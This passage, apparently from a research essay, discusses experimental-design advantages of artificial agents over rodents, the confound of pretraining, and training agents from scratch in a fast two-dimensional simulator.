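Artificial agents allow some controls that would be impossible with rats. A rat that has run one maze is no longer naive when it enters the next, but an experimenter can use a fresh copy of an agent for every test. The experimenter can also set exactly how much training each agent gets. Mice in a shared enclosure explored very different amounts, whereas an agent assigned 400 puzzles from an environment gets all 400, even if its attempts at them differ from another copy's.

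Pretraining makes the agents worse subjects than rodents in one respect, because no later training can undo it. Researchers can retrain small models on filtered text, but doing so for the largest models is very expensive.

An experimenter could instead train agents from random weights in simple worlds. Beattie and colleagues report that their two-dimensional simulator ran at about 250,000 frames per second on a single processor core, with two agents acting at random. At that speed, 64,000 episodes of 1,000 frames take a little over four minutes to simulate, so training the networks would take up nearly all the computing time. The experimenter could then repeat the crossed design many times with agents that have no earlier experience, although variety might affect such agents differently from how it affects a pretrained language model.
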